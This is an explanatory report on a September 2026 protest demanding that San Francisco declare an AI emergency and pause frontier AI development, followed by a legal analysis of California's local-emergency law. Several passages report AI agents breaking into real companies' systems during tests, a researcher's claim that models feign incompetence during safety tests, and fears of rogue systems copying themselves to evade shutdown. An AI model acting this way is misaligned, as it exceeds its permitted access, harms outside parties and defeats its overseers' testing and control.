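# The September 2026 demand that San Francisco declare a local AI state of emergency

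## What did the protesters ask San Francisco to do?

On Thursday, September 17, 2026, the protest group Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco to ask the city government to halt the development of more powerful AI inside the city limits. Michaël Trazzi, who leads the group, had announced the march a few days earlier, calling on the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to "declare an AI Emergency" and to "enforce a pause" on the development of frontier AI in the city. In effect, the group wanted the city to stop OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, from building their next models. Both are among the world's leading AI developers and have their headquarters in San Francisco.

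Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of developing stronger ones. A pause would stop that work, but people could keep using existing models such as ChatGPT and Claude. "AI Emergency", or AI state of emergency, is the protesters' own name for the declaration they wanted. California law has no category of that name. The closest is a local emergency, which a city or county may proclaim when disaster or extreme peril threatens people or property in its territory.

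The protesters addressed their request to Mayor Daniel Lurie, who heads the city's executive branch, and to the Board of Supervisors, its eleven-member legislature. Because San Francisco is both a city and a county, the Board serves as both city council and county board. When a mayor proclaims a local emergency, the Board votes on whether to confirm it, so a group that wanted a lasting declaration had reason to address both.

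Trazzi's wording in the announcement shifts from "a pause" to "a full pacing" of frontier development. Pacing something ordinarily means controlling its speed, which would still allow a good deal of development. "A full pacing" probably means a stop, but a city lawyer drafting an order would want that confirmed. The lawyer would also have to define a frontier model, set the length of the pause and choose a condition for ending it, since neither phrase specifies these.

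Stop AI is a separate San Francisco protest group with a confusingly similar name. It wants a permanent ban on AI development and was already lobbying City Hall when Trazzi announced the march.

### The march on September 17

Trazzi described the event as a "rapid-response" protest. The plan was to rally outside OpenAI from 9 to 10 a.m., walk to Anthropic for a short rally at 10:45, and leave at 11 for City Hall, whose officials would have to grant the demand. The last rally would run there from 11:30 to noon. Trazzi also invited employees of the AI companies to join the call, and marching past their offices on a working morning was a practical way to reach them.

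Two days before the march, Barmann (2026) noted in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, a news roundup on the local site SFist, that it would fall on the last day of Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's big annual conference. Barmann credited the item to the television station KRON4, which had run its own preview.

There is little coverage of the day itself. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported for the television station KTVU that about two dozen people gathered on Thursday morning. KTVU described their purpose as disapproval of artificial intelligence, which is much vaguer than what Trazzi had announced. Dreamforce was also not one of the three announced stops. The marchers may have passed the conference on their way, or some of them may have gathered there because of the crowds and cameras. KTVU first posted the story at 6:11 a.m., before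 the announced start, and last changed it at 2:52 p.m., so the count could come from almost any point in the morning.

The public demand consists of a couple of sentences in an announcement. A search found no written petition, draft declaration or proposed text for an order, though the organisers may have handed something in at City Hall. Unless they did, city officials had no document to accept, amend or reject. Anyone testing the public demand against the law has to supply most of its details first. The search also found no KRON4 report of the day, and the coverage consulted included no crowd count or description of the rally at City Hall, and no sign of whether company employees took up the invitation.

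### What the group had asked for before

Stop the AI Race had already marched twice in 2026, but it had directed its demand at the heads of AI companies and asked nothing of the city. Before the first march, on March 21, SFist (2026) quoted the organisers' only demand, that "every CEO must publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development" if all the other labs did the same. That march went from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

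A conditional promise of this kind is meant for labs whose leaders would like to stop but expect their competitors to carry on. If Anthropic stopped alone, for example, it would lose its position, and OpenAI or another company would still build the more powerful model. A promise to stop only if everyone else stops avoids this problem because it binds nobody until the last lab has signed up. Company heads could make it without trusting one another much. Once they had all made it, none of them could cite competition as a reason to continue.

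The group had some reason to think it could get the promise. Stop The AI Race noted on its event page for the second march that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. The group had asked for that at a protest against Google DeepMind in September 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the field. Trazzi was not satisfied with such remarks and argued that a chief executive who says what he expects to do has not committed to doing it.

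SFist pointed out that the organisers were not explicit about what they wanted anyone to accomplish during a pause. They were also vague about enforcement. At the March protest, Trazzi said that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*), but public statements by executives come with no inspections or penalties. And if a single company declined to promise, all the others would be free to continue. I expect any economist would call this last weakness the most serious, and it is also the one that a government with power over all the labs could fix.

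The second march, on Saturday, July 11, repeated the demand and widened it slightly. In the advance notice, Trazzi asked each chief executive to promise to stop work on stronger models if all the other big AI companies, and China, did the same. Thirteen groups took part, and the blogger Scott Alexander expected about half the crowd to come from AI safety circles and half from groups such as opponents of data centers. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*, for the news site Mission Local, that the marchers met at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay and went on to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

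Both of these marches drew more people than KTVU found in September. Campbell put the March crowd at dozens, while Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) puts it at nearly 200, including academics, former employees of AI labs and members of the campaign groups PauseAI and QuitGPT. For July, Hunter reported hundreds, and the novelist Robin Sloan, who attended, estimated the low hundreds. Sloan also had a reason for marching that doesn't depend on believing AI could cause human extinction. Sloan argued that a pause would show that people can still make choices about a powerful technology instead of leaving them all to the market.

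Turnout may have dropped to two dozen partly because the September protest was held on a Thursday morning with only a few days' notice. The earlier marches fell on Saturdays, and the organisers had time to build a coalition for July. KTVU's figure may also miss people who joined later. Still, nothing in the coverage consulted suggests a crowd large enough to put much pressure on a mayor.

Company heads could refuse to make the promise sought by the earlier demand, but a company cannot simply refuse a valid order, so the September demand did not need everyone to agree. It also dropped the condition "if every other lab does the same", which had protected companies from having to stop while their competitors continued. A San Francisco order could at most reach work in San Francisco, so Google's main campus, Meta and the Chinese labs would be free to carry on. A supporter could reply that stopping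 two leading labs would make a wider agreement more likely, or would at least force Washington to respond. That is possible, but it depends on how others would react, and Trazzi's short announcement did not argue for it.

Other campaigners appealed to larger governments. In August the campaign group WeMove Europe petitioned the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause (*AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, 2026). According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), activists who rallied outside OpenAI again in October, as part of a nationwide protest, wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and called on Congress for regulation.

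### Why a city, and why that week

Trazzi argued that local authorities such as City Hall should step in because the US government had not answered calls to intervene on the pace of frontier development. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made those calls over the previous week.

Days before the demand, on Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk supported the proposal, according to Vennavally-Rao's Canadian television report *‘State of emergency’* (2026). Amodei wanted regulation, international cooperation, and outside evaluators with "employee-level" access to the companies to verify safety practices and report incidents. By Monday, the headline of Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) linked those calls to growing fears of a rogue takeover. OpenAI had meanwhile postponed its plan to sell shares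 to the public, and Barmann mentioned both this and Amodei's essay as background to the march.

The heads of the AI labs were now publicly asking for a slowdown, which helped the protesters because an official who declared an emergency could quote them. In March, Trazzi had already argued that the case for a pause did not rest on activists' fears, since these lab heads themselves called the risk real. He worried most about AI that could automate AI research and improve itself, which he thought could lead to human extinction.

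But Amodei called for a slowdown, which is weaker than the halt Trazzi wanted, and he proposed rules that would cover the industry and reach across borders. A mayor has little power to make such rules. One can agree with the whole essay and still think that a halt in one city is a poor way to carry it out.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who had spoken at the group's March protest, was closer to Trazzi on substance. He welcomed the calls to slow down but told Vennavally-Rao that they did not go far enough or fast enough. He said safety tests "basically don't work" because an AI system can behave well or feign incompetence during tests. He thought that without a change of course, humanity would more likely than not permanently lose control to rogue AI within five years. He also thought there was little time to act, because people can still unplug a rogue system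 today, but one that had copied itself across many computers would be very hard to find and shut down.

If Krueger is right about this, the word "emergency" is easier to defend, because by the time the harm is visible it could be too late to act. But the forecast is far from settled. An Anthropic safety researcher had given a lower figure, putting the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than one in ten, and some people dismissed even that as exaggerated. Krueger's remedy was also "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium", which no city can declare.

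The complaint about Washington had a longer history. The president had signed an order against separate state AI laws, and in March the White House released a framework for national AI legislation. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reports that in late July employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help slow the industry down. Trazzi's group set out seven weeks later. The petition makes the invitation to company staff seem more realistic, since some of them had already signed a similar request.

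A series of security incidents before the petition gave the organisers another reason for it. During the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into outside companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said they happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models were supposed to be working in a simulation. It judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its own models in August, also during testing.

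WeMove Europe described the Meta case as the third time in a few weeks that an AI system had "gone rogue". This campaign language blurs the difference between a model that escapes its developers' intended limits while pursuing a test task and one that sets out to free itself from human control. Entering a real company's network during a test is a serious failure of the first kind, but Anthropic's account doesn't describe the second. The incidents were still more useful to the protesters than any forecast, because they had already happened and the companies had admitted them.

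On September 3, two weeks before the march, state lawmakers called for a pact among the AI companies. Because it would depend on the companies agreeing with one another, the pact was closer in form to what Stop the AI Race had wanted in March and July than to what it wanted in September. By the middle of the month, company heads wanted governments to act, while Trazzi wanted action from the city.

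### The campaign already under way at City Hall

Stop AI had gone to City Hall first. The group is loosely organised and has its roots in the East Bay, across the water from San Francisco. It uses nonviolent protest to demand a permanent international ban on AI development, which its members believe will probably lead to human extinction. Since 2024, police have arrested several members at blockades of AI offices and other protests.

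In one of those blockades, on February 22, 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn, a lead organiser and former City College professor, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. A jury found her guilty of four misdemeanors, although her lawyer said the judge dismissed one of the charges, for obstructing business, on free-speech grounds. The court sentenced her to two weeks in jail, beginning on August 14, 2026, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. These details come from Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, which covered the press conference Stop AI held outside City Hall after the sentencing, with about 20 supporters present.

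Kaufmyn said the group was turning from company executives to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". The court order probably made protests at OpenAI harder, but Kaufmyn said the shift had begun before it. She hoped to win over all the supervisors, especially Board President Rafael Mandelman, whom she had known since his time on the board of City College.

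From September 1, members of Stop AI made their case during public comment at the Board's meetings, when anyone may speak briefly to the supervisors. California's open-meetings law generally bars a local body from acting on matters not on its agenda, so speakers can put a request on the record, but a supervisor usually has to take it up before the Board can vote.

On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter, then 45, began a hunger strike on a folding chair near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters. A message on a chalkboard beside him called on the company to stop the race to general intelligence. Morgan (2026) described the scene in the magazine UnHerd. By September 4, 2026, Reichstadter was on hunger strike again, and this time he wanted an emergency order from the government.

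Reichstadter's demand was in one respect more exact than a call to declare an emergency, because it was for an emergency order, a binding rule that officials issue under a proclaimed local emergency. A declaration alone would not stop anyone from training a model; officials would also have to issue an order. Trazzi's announcement used the word "enforce" but left the means to the city. The two campaigns also had different goals, since Stop AI wanted AI development to stop for good and Stop the AI Race wanted a pause. The coverage consulted doesn't show whether they coordinated. But the idea of using the city's emergency powers against AI companies was not new to San Francisco by September 17, since the supervisors had been hearing from Stop AI for more than two weeks.

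## How did city officials respond?

A search found no record that San Francisco declared an AI emergency between September 17 and early December 2026, or that any official introduced or debated one. It also found no public response to the demand, including a refusal, from Mayor Lurie, his office, Board President Rafael Mandelman or any other supervisor. The search covered news coverage and the titles of the mayor's press releases up to November 23. It did not cover the Board's agendas, minutes or bill texts, so it could have missed a supervisor raising the subject at an unreported meeting.

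### The mayor's releases and the Board's calendar

The San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *News from the Office of the Mayor* (2026) lists 34 releases between the march and November 23, none with AI in the title. The first, on September 21, celebrated a state law against sideshows, which are illegal street gatherings where drivers perform stunts. Mayor Lurie did declare a local emergency on October 23, but it was to prepare the city for El Niño storms.

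The list of releases is good evidence that Lurie had not declared an AI emergency by November 23, because a declaration would almost certainly have got its own release, as the El Niño one did. The list is weaker evidence about whether he said anything on the subject. The office's titles from earlier in 2026 don't mention AI either, so his staff may not put the word in headlines. He could also have answered a reporter's question or written privately to the organisers. Still, his office issues short statements on many subjects, including one in August on San Francisco winning the 2028 baseball All-Star Game, so he could have quickly given the protesters a public answer if he had wanted to.

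The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' response is harder to judge. Its *Legislation Introduced 2026* (2026) has entries for nine dates from September 22 to December 1, but doesn't give the subjects of the bills. It also includes the rule that a committee must wait at least 30 days before considering a measure that would create or revise major city policy. A pause on frontier AI would surely count as major policy, so if a supervisor had introduced one on September 22, the committee could not have considered it before October 22 unless the Board used one of its faster emergency procedures.

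Supervisors could also have passed a resolution, which can state the Board's view or ask someone to do something without making law. They had just used one to call on the health company Kaiser to limit AI in its mental health services, as Gokhale (2026) reported in *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*. A similar resolution urging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down would have needed no emergency powers and very little drafting. The coverage consulted mentions no such resolution.

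Officials may have stayed silent for ordinary reasons. They may have had nothing in writing to answer, and the rally, where Torrez reported two dozen people, was small by the standards of San Francisco politics. Responding could also have been awkward. A supervisor who said yes would have had to explain how a city could stop the work, while one who said no might have had to say whether Amodei's warnings were exaggerated. No official has said they stayed silent to avoid these problems.

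Three days after the march, Redmond (2026) wrote in *AI operators aren't slowing down*, a column for the news site 48 Hills, that these companies were a growing threat to democracy. But the question for Lurie in the column's subheading was whether he would support public power, meaning a city-owned electricity supply. He was due to answer it within days.

### Stop AI and Rafael Mandelman

Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI knew Supervisor Mandelman from City College. She told Gazetteer SF that he had come to her divorce party years earlier, and that she had singled him out among the supervisors "because I have such a warm place in my heart for him".

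This account of an old acquaintance and a plan comes from Kaufmyn. According to the headline, she hopes to "reconnect" with Mandelman, which suggests that they were not in regular contact. The article includes no comment from him and reports no meeting between them about AI. Mandelman normally chairs the Board's meetings, so he has probably heard Stop AI's public comments in person, but a search found no record of what he thought of them.

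His support would have counted for more than one of the Board's eleven votes, because the president assigns bills to committees and appoints the committees' members, so he can help a measure get an early, friendly hearing. If Kaufmyn had won him over, there would probably be some trace of it by December, such as a hearing or a bill with the president's name on it. The coverage consulted contains no such trace, but because of the gap in the Board's record, this is only weak evidence that Kaufmyn did not win his support.

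Gazetteer SF also wrote that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in San Francisco despite a growing public outcry over data centers and the risks of AI. The supervisors did respond to the concern about data centers. Two days before the march, *San Francisco supervisors seek 45-day pause on new data centers* (Agcaoili, 2026) reported that members of the Board wanted to stop approving new ones while the city updated its rules. Data centers need the city's permission, so they are a much more familiar problem for supervisors than human extinction.

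### What the mayor stood to lose

Lurie had been trying to convince businesses that the city wanted them. In January, nearly a year into Lurie's term, *‘We took our business community for granted,’ San Francisco’s new mayor admits* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his view that the city government had become an adversary to its own economy. The Fortune article included a photograph of him at Fortune Brainstorm AI, the magazine's AI conference in San Francisco. Ordering OpenAI and Anthropic to stop developing new models would have been about the most adversarial thing he could do to the AI industry.

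So far as the record shows, Mayor Lurie treated AI as a housing problem in the week before the march. On September 10, he used the word "emergency" to describe the city's rents, which had risen 26 percent in a year. Mission Local (2026) attributed the rise to AI and reported that his measures were meant to help tenants stay in their homes. The following weekend, Amodei published his essay and talk of AI doom dominated social media. Lurie instead posted a TikTok about the rent crisis, and Gazetteer SF's *What should we make of the AI doomsday campaign?* (2026) made fun of its background music.

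A search found no reliable figure for the AI companies' share of San Francisco's jobs or office market. According to Focal News' *SF Supervisor Pushes 18-Month Moratorium on AI Labs in Industrial Zones* (2026), Anthropic signed a lease for 98,000 square feet at 2000–2040 Folsom Street, in addition to its headquarters on Howard Street. The company raised $81.3 billion in a public share offering on November 19, the largest such offering ever, and Gazetteer SF's *Faced with global extinction, anti-AI protestors ask Anthropic to 'please stop'* (2026) put its value at $1.5 trillion. A mayor would have to expect a company with that much money to fight an order in court, and perhaps to move the work elsewhere during the case.

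This boom did not make everyone in the city better off. Mission Local noted that observers expected housing prices to rise even further once the big AI companies went public, and more than two-thirds of San Franciscans rent. Standing up to the labs might have won some votes. But renters worried about their landlord do not necessarily want AI research halted, and Lurie could offer them help with rent and evictions without a halt. Gazetteer SF reported on November 4 that the measures and candidates he favored had swept the previous day's election. That also strengthened his position, so he had little reason to change course.

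Officials could also find reasons to distrust the alarm. In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to waive antitrust law, which normally bars agreements between competitors, so that the AI companies could coordinate a slowdown. Cydney Hayes of Gazetteer SF described the result as a legal cartel and reported that people on both the left and the right were talking about regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Hayes thought some insiders might be genuinely frightened, but both companies were preparing to sell shares, and a cynic could say that they wanted more control over prices and profits. Hayes guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

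That suspicion is reasonable when applied to the companies, but it is a weak objection to the protesters. Trazzi was asking the city to order the labs to stop, with no promise that their competitors would stop too. It is hard to see how that would have helped Anthropic sell its shares. An official who thought Amodei's proposal was self-serving could still have supported the march, and might even have preferred the protesters' demand because the companies would not be writing the terms.

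### Connie Chan and the race for Congress

At least one supervisor, Connie Chan, had to discuss AI in public that autumn. She was running for the seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi was giving up, against Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency and incident reporting by frontier AI developers. They debated at the public broadcaster KQED on October 1, two weeks after the march.

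Both candidates thought that AI must be regulated but disagreed about how, according to KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026). The article covered what they would do in Washington, since the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI and experts were pressing Congress for one. It listed worries ranging from mass job loss to nuclear war driven by computers.

This shows that Chan favors AI regulation, but it is weak evidence of her view on the September demand. A person can want Congress to regulate AI and still doubt that a city should try, or that declaring an emergency is the way to do it. The coverage consulted does not show that anyone asked Chan about a local emergency, although she was one of the eleven people the protesters had addressed their demand to.

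The election took place on November 3. A search found no report of the result, though Gazetteer SF described the mood at the two candidates' parties that night as "decidedly different". If Chan won, she would leave the Board for Congress in January, and the Board would have one fewer member on record as supporting AI regulation.

Another supervisor, Jackie Fielder, proposed legislation that would make companies seek Planning Commission approval before using certain light industrial buildings. Focal News linked the legislation to Anthropic's lease on Folsom Street. Community groups feared that the AI boom would push residents and jobs out of the Mission and Bayview-Hunters Point. Supervisors moved the legislation forward on December 7. Waldron (2026), in *S.F. supervisors move to regulate AI labs*, described a debate about how far the city should accommodate firms that want buildings where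 blue-collar workers used to have jobs. A supervisor could vote for these controls without having a view on whether AI is dangerous, and a lab that lost the space could train the same model in an ordinary office district.

### The protests in November

The demand on City Hall seems to have faded after September. The coverage consulted does not show Stop the AI Race repeating it later, and the activists outside OpenAI in October were appealing to Congress. Another march, in November, called for an international AI treaty, which only national governments can sign. A search found no report that the marchers also asked the city for anything.

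On November 19, nine weeks after the September march, about 150 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters a few hours after its shares began trading. Roughly a third were journalists and about a hundred were protesters, four times the number that KTVU reported in September. At least two groups had separately called for people to gather there. The day before, Stop AI had told the press that it wanted "immediate government action to halt the IPO" and to shut down Anthropic's race to superintelligence. It did not say which government should act. Federal regulators oversee share offerings, so San Francisco's mayor could not have halted this one, and it was too late for anyone to halt it once trading had begun.

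The other group, Ban RSI, takes its name from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps improving itself without human help. Its organisers included Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, and Lauren Mangla of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, said that two people at frontier companies had separately told him the public would demand Nuremberg trials if it understood what was happening inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September had set off a week of public alarm, said he was optimistic about humanity's future if the companies agreed to slow down and accept strict regulation.

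Gazetteer SF also noted that Anthropic's disclosure to investors spent more than 90 pages on catastrophic and existential risks. The document would have been very useful to campaigners seeking an emergency declaration, because the company had written it for people who were about to buy its shares. But a search found no sign that anyone at the rally took it to City Hall.

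## Would AI risk count as a local emergency in law?

If someone had taken Anthropic's disclosure to City Hall, the city's lawyers would have had to compare it with the California Emergency Services Act's definition of a local emergency. An attack by AI agents that disabled ambulance dispatch would probably meet that definition on the day it happened. The danger that worried the protesters comes from models that the companies are still developing, and it probably falls short, mainly because the definition covers only dangers that a city needs its neighbours' help to fight. San Francisco's own Charter has looser wording, but judges have read a limit into it that would be a different obstacle for the protesters.

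### The state and city definitions

The Act defines a local emergency in section 8558 of the Government Code, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces. There must be "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril to the safety of persons and property" inside the city or county that proclaims the emergency. Listed causes include fire, flood, epidemic, riot and cyberterrorism, as well as "other conditions", except those resulting from a labor controversy. The conditions must be, or be likely to be, beyond the control of the city's own staff, equipment and facilities. They must also require "the combined forces of other political subdivisions to combat", meaning other local governments such as neighbouring cities and counties. The definition separately covers energy shortages that the state's utilities regulator cannot handle.

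AI is not among the examples. Lawmakers have added two technological threats, cyberterrorism in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) and electromagnetic pulse attacks in LegiScan's *CA SB468*, which took effect in January 2023. Counsel Stack's *California § 8558*, a 2026 copy of the section, lists no later amendment. We can infer little from the omission of AI, since both changes came before most politicians had thought about it. A draft bill on the legislation site LegiPlex would add landslides and "preexisting conditions exacerbated by climate change". Its drafters may have doubted that "other conditions" covered a danger that builds up slowly, and a lawyer might have the same doubt about AI.

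San Francisco has its own wording in two places. Under section 3.100 of the Charter, the city's basic law, the mayor has special powers in "an emergency threatening the lives, property or welfare of the City and County". This is broader than the state definition. The clause, as reproduced in SFO's *Article III*, lists no causes and doesn't require that the danger exceed the city's resources or that other governments help, and a threat to "welfare" is enough. The wording is also current. Measure F, which was on the November 3, 2026 ballot, would change other parts of section 3.100 but leave the emergency clause unchanged, according to the text printed in GrowSF's *Changes to Executive Branch Management*.

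Chapter 7 of the city's Administrative Code is closer to state law. It keeps the requirements about city resources and outside help, but it covers the "actual or threatened existence" of disaster or extreme peril, while the state definition mentions only existence. The chapter also empowers the mayor to proclaim the "existence or threatened existence" of a local emergency. Its list of causes is older and shorter than the state's and includes sabotage but not cyberterrorism, though the omission hardly matters because the list is only illustrative. The Petaluma Municipal Code's *2.32.020 Definition* uses nearly the same language, and both cities passed theirs in 1972, so "threatened" was probably standard drafting and is weak evidence that San Francisco meant to go further than the state.

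Mayors normally rely on all of these laws at once. For example, the San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *Forty-Second Supplement to Mayoral Proclamation Declaring the Existence of a Local Emergency* (2021), a COVID order, cites the state Act, the Charter and the Code. A careful city lawyer would want an AI proclamation to meet the state definition too, but a recent case suggests that a city can sometimes declare an emergency without meeting it.

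In 2023 Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles declared a homelessness emergency under a city ordinance with numerical triggers, such as having more than twice as many homeless people as interim beds. Fix the City sued, partly because homelessness is not a ground for a local emergency in section 8558. The Court of Appeal ruled for Los Angeles in February 2026. According to FindLaw's copy of *Fix the City, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles*, the judges found that the state definition is "not all-inclusive", so a city with its own charter can define other kinds of emergency and respond with its own resources.

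San Francisco's supervisors could try a similar ordinance for AI, under which an emergency would begin when, for example, a lab in the city confirms that a model has copied itself outside the company's control. But the judges stressed that Los Angeles was organising its own response to conditions that existed only within its territory. Frontier AI development happens in many places, and the protesters wanted the city to direct private companies. The ruling therefore gives much more support for calling AI risk an emergency than for ordering a pause.

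### Two cases tested against the state definition

The protesters want the mayor to proclaim an emergency because OpenAI and Anthropic are training models that could escape human control, even though every system in the city works normally. This differs from a case where AI agents have already broken into the computers of San Francisco's hospitals and emergency dispatch center, so that nurses can't open patient records and dispatchers can't see where the ambulances are.

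The dispatch attack clearly puts people and property in extreme peril, since people still have heart attacks and buildings still catch fire while the computers are down. The protesters' case can also meet this requirement if its factual claims are right, because peril means danger and nobody has to have died yet. David Krueger's forecast of a probable loss of control within five years describes an extreme peril, and even the Anthropic researcher's lower figure would be an intolerable risk in a bridge or a vaccine.

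The word "existence" is harder for the protesters to satisfy, because the perilous conditions have to exist when the mayor proclaims the emergency, even if the harm comes later. Supporters should therefore base the proclamation on something already true, not on a forecast alone. They could cite the summer break-ins, which showed that existing models could enter real companies' systems against the wishes of the models' developers. They could add that companies in the city are making such models more capable without a reliable way to control them. That claim would describe present conditions, though the companies would dispute parts of it.

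The location of the threat is not a major obstacle to treating it as a local emergency. In the dispatch attack, the patients are in San Francisco, so it makes no difference if the agents run on servers in another country. Smoke from a distant wildfire can likewise endanger a city. In the protesters' case, a global catastrophe would endanger San Franciscans along with everyone else. COVID was a worldwide problem and still a local emergency. The labs' San Francisco addresses matter more to whether the city could enforce an order than to whether its residents are in danger.

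Cyberterrorism is on the list of causes, but it might not cover every version of the dispatch attack. Terrorism usually implies an intent to frighten people or coerce a government, whereas an AI agent might disable a hospital while recklessly pursuing an unrelated task. In that case, the city could rely on "other conditions". The Act's statement of purpose, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 8550*, also covers manmade emergencies, so an attack would not be excluded because software carried it out.

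AI risk isn't on the list, so the protesters would have to rely on "other conditions." Judges have read this phrase broadly before. In October 2006, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger declared a state of emergency over prison overcrowding, which isn't on the list either, and the Court of Appeal upheld it. A state of emergency is declared by the Governor and has nearly the same definition as a local emergency. The *Fix the City* judges later described the listed conditions as ones that can affect several local governments at once or spread between them. A rogue AI system that copies itself from one network to another would fit that description fairly well.

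### Needing help from other governments

The two cases differ in the strain on the city's resources and the need for outside help. After the dispatch attack, ambulance crews would lack proper directions and hospitals might have to turn patients away. Neighbouring counties could answer emergency calls, lend ambulances and take in patients. Enabling this help, called mutual aid, is one of the Act's main purposes.

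Even an attack on the dispatch system would count as a local emergency only if it exceeded, or was likely to exceed, what San Francisco could handle. It might not qualify if technicians restored the system from a backup within an hour, or if staff managed with radios and paper. A mayor could ask for help before the city ran out of ambulances, because a likely shortage is enough.

The protesters' case seems to fit this test poorly. If the mayor proclaimed an emergency because Anthropic was training a model, it is unclear what help Oakland or San Mateo County would send, since training puts no immediate strain on firefighters or nurses. Mutual aid would also be impossible after human extinction, because nobody in neighbouring areas would be alive to provide it. The protesters wanted the city to order companies to stop, and it could write that order without borrowing police from elsewhere.

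A supporter could answer with the prison ruling. According to FindLaw's copy of *California Correctional Peace Officers' Association v. Schwarzenegger*, the prison officers' union argued that the Governor had to show that the emergency would require help from other governments. The judges rejected this reading on grammatical grounds. They held that the words "are or are likely to" apply to the need for help as well as to the lack of resources, so a likely need for help is enough. They also counted the likely later consequences of leaving the overcrowding unaddressed, such as infectious diseases spreading from the prisons to the public and then burdening local health services.

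One can build a similar chain of argument for AI. If development continues, agents will get better at breaking into computer systems, someone will lose control of them or use them for an attack, and the attack will overwhelm a hospital. San Francisco will then need help from its neighbours. Under the state Act, this is a better argument than the one about extinction, because it ends with a disaster that other local governments can help fight. It would also be easier to prove, since AI agents have already broken into companies' systems.

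But the prison chain began with problems that had already reached local governments. The state held more than 166,000 prisoners, over 15,000 of them in gymnasiums and other spaces not meant for housing. County jails were holding people who should have been in state prison, and at least one had released inmates early to make room. The union did not dispute the Governor's facts. Nothing in the coverage consulted suggests that a local government needed its neighbours' help after the summer's AI break-ins. The companies would also contest nearly every link in the AI chain, including whether one more San Francisco model makes such an attack likely.

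The protesters' case probably fails the state definition here. An attack on a hospital in another city would make it considerably stronger, particularly if that city had to ask its neighbours for help. San Francisco officials could then cite that attack and explain why the same was likely to happen in their own city.

### Acting before the harm arrives

Officials can legally declare an emergency before anyone is hurt. The best authority for this in San Francisco is a wartime dispute over streetcar workers' pay. The city was due to take over the Market Street Railway, a private streetcar company, on September 29, 1944. About 90 percent of the company's staff planned to leave because the city would pay them as beginners. The mayor learned of this around August 1 and issued the first of three emergency proclamations on August 8, seven weeks before the takeover, to give the company's staff the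 same pay as the city's existing streetcar workers.

William Petros, a taxpayer, objected that an emergency exists only after a disaster such as an earthquake or a bombing. In *Mullins v. Henderson*, the 1946 appeal decision, Knight rejected this because the Charter covered emergencies "involving or threatening" lives, property or welfare, and did not limit them to natural disasters and the like. The streetcars were still running when the mayor acted, but without his order the city would have had to shut down the Market Street lines and spend about a year training new staff, while its port was sending troops and weapons to the Pacific.

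More recent mayors have also declared emergencies early. Mayor London Breed proclaimed the COVID emergency on February 25, 2020, over the "imminent spread" of the virus in the city, according to deputy city attorneys Pearson and Russi (2020) in *Process for Board of Supervisors Action on Emergency Orders*. Mayor Lurie issued his El Niño declaration to prepare for storms that had not yet arrived.

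The state definition of a local emergency lists "the Governor's warning of an earthquake or volcanic prediction" as one cause, so a local emergency can begin before any earthquake or eruption. The definition also lacks the word "imminent", which appears in the same section's definition of a war emergency. Pearson and Russi note that a local health emergency requires an "imminent and proximate threat" of a disease or a dangerous substance. A supporter can therefore argue that lawmakers chose not to require imminence for local emergencies.

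Krueger's worry about timing strengthens this argument, since a law that applied only after a rogue system had spread would come too late. His forecast of a 50 percent chance of losing control within five years works out to a little over 1 percent a month if the risk is spread evenly. An ordinary ordinance on a pause would take at least two months, counting the 30-day wait in committee and the 30 days before most ordinances take effect, and the risk over that period would be more than 2 percent. A mayor would be unlikely to wait that long for a committee if a flood had the same chance of destroying the city.

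Officials in the earlier cases, however, knew much more about what was coming. The mayor in 1944 knew how many workers planned to leave and when, and his head of utilities could explain what would happen when they did. Breed was dealing with a known disease that was already making people sick. An El Niño forecast is less exact, but San Francisco has plenty of experience with storms. Nobody can say when people would lose control of AI or which model would cause it, and experts disagree about whether it will happen at all. The 1 percent monthly risk figure is only as reliable as Krueger's forecast.

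The earthquake example also supports the other side. Lawmakers required a warning from the Governor, who can consult the state's scientists before alarming the public, rather than accepting any geologist's prediction. That requirement would seem unnecessary if a city could treat any serious expert's forecast as an emergency.

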